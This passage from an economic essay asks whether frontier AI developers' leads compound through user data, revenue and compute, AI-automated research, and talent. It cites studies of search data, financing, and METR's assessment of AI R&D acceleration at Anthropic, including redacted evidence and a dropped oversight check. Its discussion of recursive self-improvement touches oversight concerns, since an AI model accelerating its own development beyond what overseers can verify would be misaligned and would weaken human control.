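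That last figure comes from *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), which examined both how data affects quality and how quality affects users. The researchers followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Microsoft's Bing and measured how clicks changed as Bing reordered its results. Each doubling of the number of searches added roughly the same amount to the click rate. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

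With returns like these, a leader that always has twice as much data as its rival stays a fixed distance ahead in quality. Its lead compounds only if that distance keeps increasing its share of users. If Google has five times as much data as Bing, the estimate implies that 1% more data raises the click rate by about 0.03%. If data grows in proportion to use, the loop gain reaches 1 only if a 1% rise in the click rate attracts about 30% more use.

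Allcott and colleagues' field experiment suggests that users are much less sensitive than that. They recruited 2,354 desktop users and recorded their searches with a browser extension. They paid some Google users to try Bing, and for some of this group the extension reversed the order of Bing's results. Those users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop was not statistically significant, though the true drop could have been as large as 9 points.

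Lack of experience with Bing did much more to keep people on Google than Google's larger store of data did. When researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% chose Bing. But 58% agreed to use Bing for two weeks for $10, and a third of those kept it when they chose again without payment. In the researchers' simulations, giving Google's data to Bing left Google's share of the American desktop market at 88.9%. Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%. So a leader can have the most users and the most data even if the data isn't why its users stay.

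The data estimate is less certain than the experiment, as Allcott and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from new queries and has to be extrapolated to common ones. It also describes a company that already had a great deal of data. Cliqz had far less, so both results fit a learning curve that is steep at first and then flattens. Data may keep new firms out of search while making little difference between the two largest.

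### What changes with AI agents

Developers could learn more from an AI agent's records than from search clicks. A click shows little about why a search succeeded, while an agent's record can include the request, every step, the mistakes, and whether the customer accepted the result. Outsiders might have no substitute for these records, and older data may not help much. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, a company whose AI agent arranged meetings by email, who argued that Google's huge store of emails and calendar data contained no negotiations between an agent and a person. The first company to deploy agents widely in a new kind of work could therefore gain data that even a much larger company lacks.

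However, the operator may not have permission to use those records. Hagiu points out that OpenAI already sold businesses customised models whose learning did not pass into the general model. A customer's use of such a model gives the operator only within-user learning, which can make it harder for that customer to leave but does not help the operator win new customers.

Stored personal context also makes an assistant hard to replace, because a new one would not know the user's projects, contacts and preferences. If the operator uses what it learns from some users to improve the assistant for others, Hagiu and Wright's network effect applies. A rival might weaken this advantage by having its own agent read the user's files and messages and reconstruct most of the context. Transferring the assistant's memory directly would be easier, but an assistant that obeys its operator will refuse to export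 it if the operator wants to keep customers from leaving.

Synthetic data, which a model generates, could reduce a company's need for data from its users. In programming, a model can attempt millions of exercises while software checks the answers, so a company with few customers can still produce useful training data. But generating it takes compute, so the advantage may move from the company with the most users to the one with the most chips. User records will probably remain most valuable where software can't check the answer, as in a sales negotiation or a legal dispute.

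### Is there a threshold for monopoly?

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, apply the data loop to companies that sell AI models. Each company turns use into training data at a certain rate, and a fraction of its data goes out of date each year. The ratio of the first rate to the second measures the strength of the loop. Zhang and Zhang simulated four companies, one of which started with 10% more data than the others. When the ratio was below about 1.5, the advantage faded and the companies ended with equal market shares. Above that, the leader took the whole market.

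The threshold is a useful idea, but the number 1.5 has little support. Zhang and Zhang did not estimate the ratio for any real company, and they chose 1.2 as their baseline because it was below the threshold. The ratio also depends on the units used to measure use and data, so a company's records must be converted into the model's units before the company can be compared with the threshold.

Their formula does not produce the threshold either. It predicts monopoly when the product of three factors exceeds 0.6, the strength of the force that pulls companies back together. The first factor is the yearly inflow of data divided by the yearly loss. The formula assumes a steady state, in which inflow and loss are equal, so this factor is always 1. At baseline, the other two factors are 1.875 for customers' sensitivity to quality and 0.845 for the productivity of data. The product is about 1.58,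 so the formula predicts monopoly at every ratio, including the baseline ratio, at which the simulated market is stable. Only the simulation therefore supports the threshold. A robustness test of 500 runs varied the ratio by up to 20% from baseline, between 0.96 and 1.44, so no run crossed 1.5.

Several other assumptions need testing. The model assumes increasing returns, so that doubling both data and compute more than doubles the gain in capability. It treats every unit of use as equally informative. It also assumes that a company gets data only from its own customers, which leaves out public, purchased and synthetic data, and anything the company learns from a rival's outputs. Zhang and Zhang argue that AI has been moving towards the threshold as developers rely more on user feedback, but they don't measure the trend.

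### What to look for in a particular operator

The most informative test would repeat Klein and colleagues' experiment on an AI model. The operator would train two versions with the same method and compute, but leave the latest year of user records out of one. It would then compare them on tasks that customers pay for. An auditor could then offer each version to a random group of customers and measure how many leave the weaker one. Outsiders who can't run these tests can look for the following signs.

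| Observation | The loop is probably strong if | The loop is probably weak if |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to train | most use feeds the general model | large customers keep their records separate |
| Returns to recent data | another doubling still makes new tasks possible | quality barely changes without the latest records |
| Substitutes | rivals with few users stay behind despite similar compute | such rivals match the leader using public or synthetic data |
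| Response to quality | new customers choose the better model soon after a release | customers stay through defaults, habit or contracts |
| Personal history | it holds users while other people's data also improves the product | users can move it easily, or it improves only their own copy |
| Age of the data | old records still improve new models | the operator has to replace most of its data each year |

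## Testing the money and compute loop: does scale make further scale cheaper?

A more capable model brings in revenue and investment, which the developer spends on compute to train a better model. This loop can work where the data loop fails, because a developer can spend sales revenue on compute even if its user records are of little use.

The numbers in this example are invented, and each describes the leader relative to its nearest rival. Suppose that 1% more compute makes a model 0.4% more capable, 1% more capability brings in 1.5% more revenue, and 1% more revenue buys 1% more compute. The loop gain is then 0.4 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.6, and the lead fades unless something else sustains it. If revenue attracts enough investment that 1% more revenue brings 2% more compute, the loop gain is 1.2 and the lead compounds.

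A larger developer may get more compute from each dollar of revenue for four reasons. It can spread the cost of training over more users, its unit costs may fall with volume and experience, it may raise capital more cheaply, and suppliers of chips and power may serve it first.

### Spreading the cost of training

Suppose training a model costs $10 billion. That is $10 a user for a developer with a billion users and $100 a user for one with a hundred million. If serving each user costs $50 a year and both developers charge $100 a year, the larger makes a profit of $40 billion and the smaller loses $5 billion. The larger could cut its price to $65 and still make $5 billion, while the smaller would lose $8.5 billion at that price.

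This advantage runs out if the cost of training stays the same. A second billion users would save the larger developer only another $5 a user. But if the next model costs $30 billion to train, the two developers pay $30 and $300 a user, and the gap between them triples.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, analysed AI as an industry with high fixed costs and low costs per customer. They cited an estimate that spending on compute to train frontier models roughly tripled each year over 15 years. As training costs rise, a market of a given size has room for fewer developers. If customers pay $50 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, the market can support five developers that each spend $10 billion a year on training, but only one that spends $30 billion. If the surplus triples too, there is still room for five. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs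 or expected profits would rise faster.

They also found large economies of scope, because one model can check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice. A developer that already has a general model pays only to adapt it to a new field, while a newcomer must also pay for the general model.

### What has changed since 2024

Korinek and Vipra had already revised their view of the market once. Their first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product undercut one another until nothing is left to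 pay fixed costs.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and this spending is growing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic's revenue has therefore recently grown faster than its compute costs. If that is true across the industry, the market may have room for several developers.

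Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year and that the company has committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026. It calculates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million, and Anthropic almost certainly had far fewer than OpenAI. If current growth rates continued, the ratio of OpenAI's spending to Anthropic's would shrink by a quarter each year. OpenAI's early advantage in compute has not compounded against Anthropic, although both companies may still be pulling away from everyone else.

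### Do larger developers pay less for each unit of work?

A server costs less per request when it handles many requests at once, and a large customer base supplies enough requests to do this. Engineers also learn to get more work out of each chip. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months.

The whole industry shares much of this progress. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much work. A developer gains on its rivals only if its costs fall faster than theirs.

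Suppliers also receive much of the money. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. To pay less for servers, a developer has to design its own chips, as Google and OpenAI do, or order enough to negotiate a discount, because experience in running models does not lower the price.

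### Cheaper capital

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the project. About $35 billion of it is for Google's AI chips (TPUs), and the rest is for five data centres.

To finance the chips, investors lend to a company created for this one purchase, which buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the debt. The chip company Broadcom, which profits when customers use more TPUs, has promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent $24 billion with this protection at 5.75% interest and $4.5 billion without it at 8.5%. On $24 billion, the gap between those rates comes to $660 million a year in interest.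 Epoch AI notes that part of the gap is due to the protected lenders also having first claim on repayments.

Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in compute when it began this project, but Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI models, backs the rent on the data centres. A challenger can therefore get cheap capital too, if a rich supplier wants its business.

A high share price is another source of cheap capital. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic therefore raised the money by selling roughly a twentieth of the company, whereas at a valuation of $150 billion it would have had to sell more than half.

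### Priority access and its price

*AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. In a shortage, suppliers favour customers who can commit to years of payments. Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals. A small developer that can't make a long commitment pays the higher price for all its compute.

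Sites with electricity are scarce too. A developer needs land, a large grid connection, permits and a construction team. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack got around the shortage by using sites that several companies had already prepared.

A leader can also make capital harder for others to get. Korinek and Vipra report that in October 2024 OpenAI required investors in its latest funding round, including Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals.

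Priority access comes with very large obligations. Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026 disclosed $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The disclosed commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. If the price of compute falls faster than Anthropic expected, the contracts will put it at a disadvantage to rivals who waited and pay less.

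### Revenue or expectations?

Investors clearly paid for the start of Anthropic's expansion because they expected later returns. Even the company's optimistic projection for 2025, which Epoch AI cites, was $4.5 billion of revenue and a $5.2 billion loss before interest, tax and depreciation. Investors arranged much of the debt for the chips and data centres in early 2026, before revenue rose sharply.

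Revenue has since become much more important. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, and its costs included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Revenue therefore roughly covered the cost of running the business. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Over nine months, such adjustments made up $94 billion of a $104 billion loss, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

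But Anthropic has ordered far more compute than its present revenue can pay for. Of the $895.4 billion it has committed, $70 billion is due within a year. At the end of September, it had about twice that, $146.6 billion, in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It could survive a year without new investors, but it could meet the later commitments only if its revenue kept growing or investors returned.

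The companies that build the data centres also increasingly rely on outside money. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash their operations generate in the third quarter of 2026.

Investors' expectations can therefore make a lead compound even when revenue alone would not sustain it. In the opening illustration, investors raised the loop gain from 0.6 to 1.2. If investors became cautious and 1% more revenue again bought only 1% more compute, the loop gain would fall back to 0.6, even if the model and its customers stayed the same.

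### What if the funding stops?

Infrastructure companies may be hit first, because they pay for chips, buildings and power before the income arrives. On 14 October 2026, American inflation came in higher than expected and Anthropic told investors that its growth had slowed. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 15% that day, and Oracle's fell 9% (Lü, 2026, *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售*, Yicai). Five weeks later, Anthropic's own shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day of trading, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors may therefore keep funding a leader after they lose confidence in the companies around it, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

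Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, compares AI with the railways in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a crash unless regulators act first. Suppose two developers each lose $20 billion a year, and one has $100 billion in the bank while the other has $10 billion. If nobody will lend, the second runs out of money in six months, and the first can buy its chips and hire its staff cheaply. Both companies are weaker than before the crash, but the leader's lead has grown.

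Korinek and Vipra describe a similar history in digital platforms. Many entrants lost money for years until the losses became unsustainable, and the one or few survivors then earned monopoly profits. In AI, large companies were already absorbing smaller ones during the boom. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

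However, the firm that benefits from a bust may not be the firm that led before it. Unlike specialist developers, Google and Microsoft have profitable businesses outside AI. If Anthropic defaulted on its chip lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. A sale could let a smaller developer buy computing power far below its original cost, but a cloud company with more cash could outbid it. Merger rules and the number of solvent bidders would then determine whether the bust spread compute or concentrated it further.

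### Why the profits may go elsewhere

Even without a bust, the developer may not keep enough of what it earns to sustain the loop, because customers might receive the benefit through lower prices. In *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Zhao cites an index on which the price of Anthropic's output had fallen to a record low. Zhao also cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that AI use was growing quickly while spending was flat at best, and blames the growing share of open-weight models.

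The effect was milder at Anthropic. Its accounts show that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million from revenue between the second and third quarters, but total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Compute costs were a larger problem and helped reduce the adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15%. So far, greater use has more than made up for lower prices, but scale has not raised the margin.

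Chip makers are the other likely winners. If several developers need the same scarce chips, they bid up the price, and the seller receives much of what a better model would earn. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in AI's supply chain, argues that the chain's structure determines where market power can reside. Nvidia's large share of the chip market therefore limits how much developers can gain from scale. Nvidia's suppliers also have bargaining power, since memory now accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips.

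### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four scenarios based on how interchangeable models will become and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one. The last column of the table applies the scenarios to the money and compute loop.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Does the loop pay the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | No. Rivals can match the model cheaply, and companies that build applications benefit. |
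| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Only a little, unless one developer has much lower costs than the others. |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Low | Yes, within one field, but mainly because of special data and industry ties. |
| Big AI | No | High | Yes. Customers pay extra for the best model, and few rivals can afford to build one. |

Gahntz concludes that only the Big AI scenario would justify frontier developers' valuations, and that chip and compute providers win in all four scenarios. Someone who buys Anthropic shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation is therefore betting on Big AI. Their money also helps bring that scenario about, because it pays for larger models that fewer rivals can afford to match.

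Data centres cost tens of billions of dollars, so the frontier now looks more like one of the two high-capital scenarios. Which one depends on how much more customers will pay for the best model. Brent Crude AI could still end in monopoly if models are identical and one developer has much lower costs, because that developer can set a price that drives the others out and then raise it. Interchangeable models keep profits low only while several developers survive or new ones can enter.

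### Signs of a lasting cost advantage

An analyst can look for the following signs that a leader's scale is giving it lower costs that rivals can't match:

- The leader's cost of completing a fixed set of tasks falls faster than its rivals' costs. Falling costs across the industry don't count.
- Its margin rises while its prices fall, without a cut in research spending.
- It pays less than its rivals for the same chips and electricity, and the discount grows with each order.
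- It can borrow cheaply without a supplier's guarantee. For Anthropic's chips, the comparison to watch is between the 8.5% on the unprotected debt and what rivals pay on similar terms.
- Rivals with enough money still can't get chips or powered sites in time to compete.
- The advantage survives a new generation of chips, when older equipment loses value and rivals can buy something better.

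## Testing the AI research loop: does the leader's AI build its next lead?

Besides selling its model, a developer can use it in the research that produces the next one. A more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, which in turn make the next model more capable. This loop needs no customers and can, in principle, run on chips the developer already has.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when the AI research loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. Automating all AI research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding useful ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

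### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the same level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. The rate of discovery is the amount that research adds to algorithmic efficiency each year. Research effort combines human researchers, AI labour and experiments. Four elasticities connect them:

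| Elasticity | A 1% rise in this | changes this |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | algorithmic efficiency | the rate of discovery, if research effort stays the same |
| *b* | research effort | the rate of discovery |
| *m* | model capability | research effort |
| *s* | algorithmic efficiency | model capability |

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. This changes the rate of discovery by *a*% directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. It also makes the model *s*% more capable, which raises research effort by *m* × *s*% and the rate of discovery by a further *b* × *m* × *s*%. Since efficiency has itself risen by 1%, its percentage growth speeds up only if the rate of discovery rises by more than 1%:

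*a* + *b* × *m* × *s* > 1

In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, so progress there requires ever more research. In that case, subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* gives

[*b* / (1 − *a*)] × *m* × *s* > 1

The left side is the loop gain. The fraction *b* / (1 − *a*) is the return to research, the percentage by which a permanent 1% rise in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency. We can estimate it from past growth rates. When efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the rate of discovery grows at the same percentage rate. The growth rate of discovery is also *a* times the growth rate of efficiency plus *b* times the growth rate of research effort, so the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

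### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where 1% more algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If the index score is the natural logarithm of capability, *s* is 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if one index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

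To estimate the actual effect, the economists start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. This gives a loop gain of about 0.56, well below 1.

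With a loop gain of 0.56, AI could more than double the effect of hiring people and buying chips. If a company hires enough people to raise its research effort by 1%, the loop eventually adds another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. But progress would still slow if the company stopped hiring and buying.

### Why the result could change

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from the staff's own estimates, and an engineer who finishes tasks four times as fast does not produce four times as much research if experiments take as long as before. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and employs two of the nine economists, had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

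The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. A 2026 estimate puts the growth at tenfold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labour takes 10% of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year, while other research inputs and efficiency only triple, the return to research is 0.76 and the threshold is about 20%.

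Cunningham and colleagues are more confident that the effect of each index point is rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

The effect also grows as companies spend more on AI labour. According to 2023 estimates that the economists cite, one index point increases AI labour as much as 15% to 30% more computing power for running the model would. If a company allocates its research budget well and 10% goes to AI labour, one point raises total research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. If half goes to AI labour, one point raises it by 7.5% to 15%, and 15% is about the threshold.

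### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about one company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

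METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

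When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Because the 1.4 estimate still includes Anthropic's models, it does not show how much Anthropic's rivals have sped up.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Such a technique can speed up the whole industry without any developer's AI doing the research.

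Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR was free to disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

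Anthropic's private evidence had already differed from its public account. In August, its public risk report described AI as speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

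The pace of research can double while the loop gain is still below 1. In the earlier calculation, a gain of 0.56 can eventually more than double the effect of outside inputs. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

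Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. If algorithms and training compute each provide half of all progress, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. If labour and experiments matter equally to algorithmic progress, and compute for experiments also grows no faster than before, labour has to become nine times as productive, because algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour productivity.

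The required speed-up also increases over time, since faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast. Staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring, because ten people rarely do ten times as much as one.

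If those reports are right, the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues may already be out of date. A rise from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain triples the benefit. If the index rose by fewer than about seven points over the same period, each point raised research effort by more than the 15% threshold, though the average since early 2025 could still be below it. But staff reported both figures themselves, and a change in how they answered could produce the same result.

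### Does the leader pull away?

A leader that speeds up extends its lead only if its rivals speed up less. Suppose a leader is eight index points ahead and both sides have been gaining one point a month. The leader then doubles its pace. After a year, its lead is 20 points if the rival keeps its old pace, 14 if the rival speeds up by half, and still 8 if the rival also doubles its pace.

Rivals are using AI for research too, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows. The average gap between closed and open-weight models barely changed between October 2025 and the latest measurement, when METR thinks Anthropic was moving twice as fast. But that comparison leaves out models that companies haven't released, so it could miss a widening gap.

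The research advantage a leader gets from its AI also depends on the gap between its best internal model and the best model its rival can use, whoever made it. At 9% a point, a model eight points better doubles research effort. If the rival can rent that model, it gets the same help, and this link gives the leader no advantage over the rival.

Using models before release widens this gap. If the frontier moves two points a month, a six-week head start like the one Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview is worth three points, or about 30% more research effort. At four points a month, it is worth six points, or 68% more effort. As progress speeds up, the same release delay therefore gives a company a larger advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about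 1.7 to 1.9.

A company loses sales when it keeps its best model for its own researchers, but it can reduce that loss by selling a slightly weaker one.

A leader can also run more copies of its model. At the exchange rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a rival eight points behind needs between 3 and 11 times as much computing power to get the same amount of AI labour. A rival with far more chips, perhaps a large cloud company, might manage this. But if the leader has both the better model and more chips, the two advantages multiply.

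But more AI labour may soon stop helping. METR researchers tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars a run. If other research tasks follow the same pattern, a rival needs only enough chips to reach that point, and any advantage the leader still has must come from its better model.

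Secrecy lets the leader keep its AI's discoveries from rivals. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Obedient AI makes secrets easier to keep, because fewer people need to know them. But rivals can still find the same methods independently, and their own AI will help them do it faster.

Outsiders could judge much of this if companies published a few figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Assessing a lead requires these figures from at least two companies, and METR's assessment covered only Anthropic.

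### What could slow the loop

The number of human researchers might matter little once AI can do their work. Eth and Davidson of Forethought argue that, soon after full automation, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. But researchers also need to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If labour and experiments matter equally, ten times as much labour speeds up discovery by a factor of about three, but if every discovery requires a fixed number of experiments, extra labour doesn't speed it up. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

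Thomas Kwa of METR uses code output to test whether work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If it is, a company's code output can grow only so much. For example, if coding used to take half of everyone's time, output could at most double. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer added per day. This suggests that other work is not a strict bottleneck, unless much of the new code has little value because engineers now test weaker ideas. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with this argument. METR's assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

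Training compute could be a more lasting limit. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training was about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The economists give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. If efficiency rises from 10 to 100, the capability of a developer with 10 units of compute stays at 100, while that of a developer with 20 units doubles from 200 to 400. Even a discovery that everyone shares could therefore extend the lead of the developer with the most compute.

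Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this bias may exist partly because companies expected to have more compute each year, so their researchers looked for methods that worked at large scale. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers might instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs, and the loop could continue.

Data could also slow the loop. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data. Filtering the text used in early training probably gives a one-time gain. Later training relies more on exercises that software can mark, which AI may be able to help design.

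Even if progress accelerates, the acceleration may be limited to a few kinds of work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45%. Even making that process free would only halve the total, so progress would stall until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A spurt could still last long enough for a leader to get far ahead, especially if its rivals' spurts start later.

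AI has improved most at work that software can check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added tasks that need more judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

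*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to check benchmark estimates of the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. This gap is another reason for caution about forecasts that extend benchmark trends directly to research. The loop can still work with shorter tasks, though, if people choose the direction and AI does enough of the steps between their decisions.

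Revenue from a better model could relieve several of these bottlenecks by buying chips for training and experiments. Davidson and colleagues (2026), whose framework Cunningham and colleagues adopt, showed that loops in different sectors can sustain an acceleration together even when none could alone, as the revenue and research leads did in the earlier example. Suppose the research loop provides 0.56 of the required gain of 1. If the company's compute grows in proportion to its compute budget, training compute adds 6.5 times the percentage by which one index point raises that budget. A budget increase of about 7% per point would then bring the total above 1, even without counting experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than research on existing chips.

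## Testing talent capture: does the leader gather the people others would need?

A lead can also help a developer attract researchers. The developer can offer them high pay, shares that may rise in value, plenty of compute for experiments, and colleagues who have already trained strong models. If the recruits extend the lead, the developer can offer even more to the next ones.

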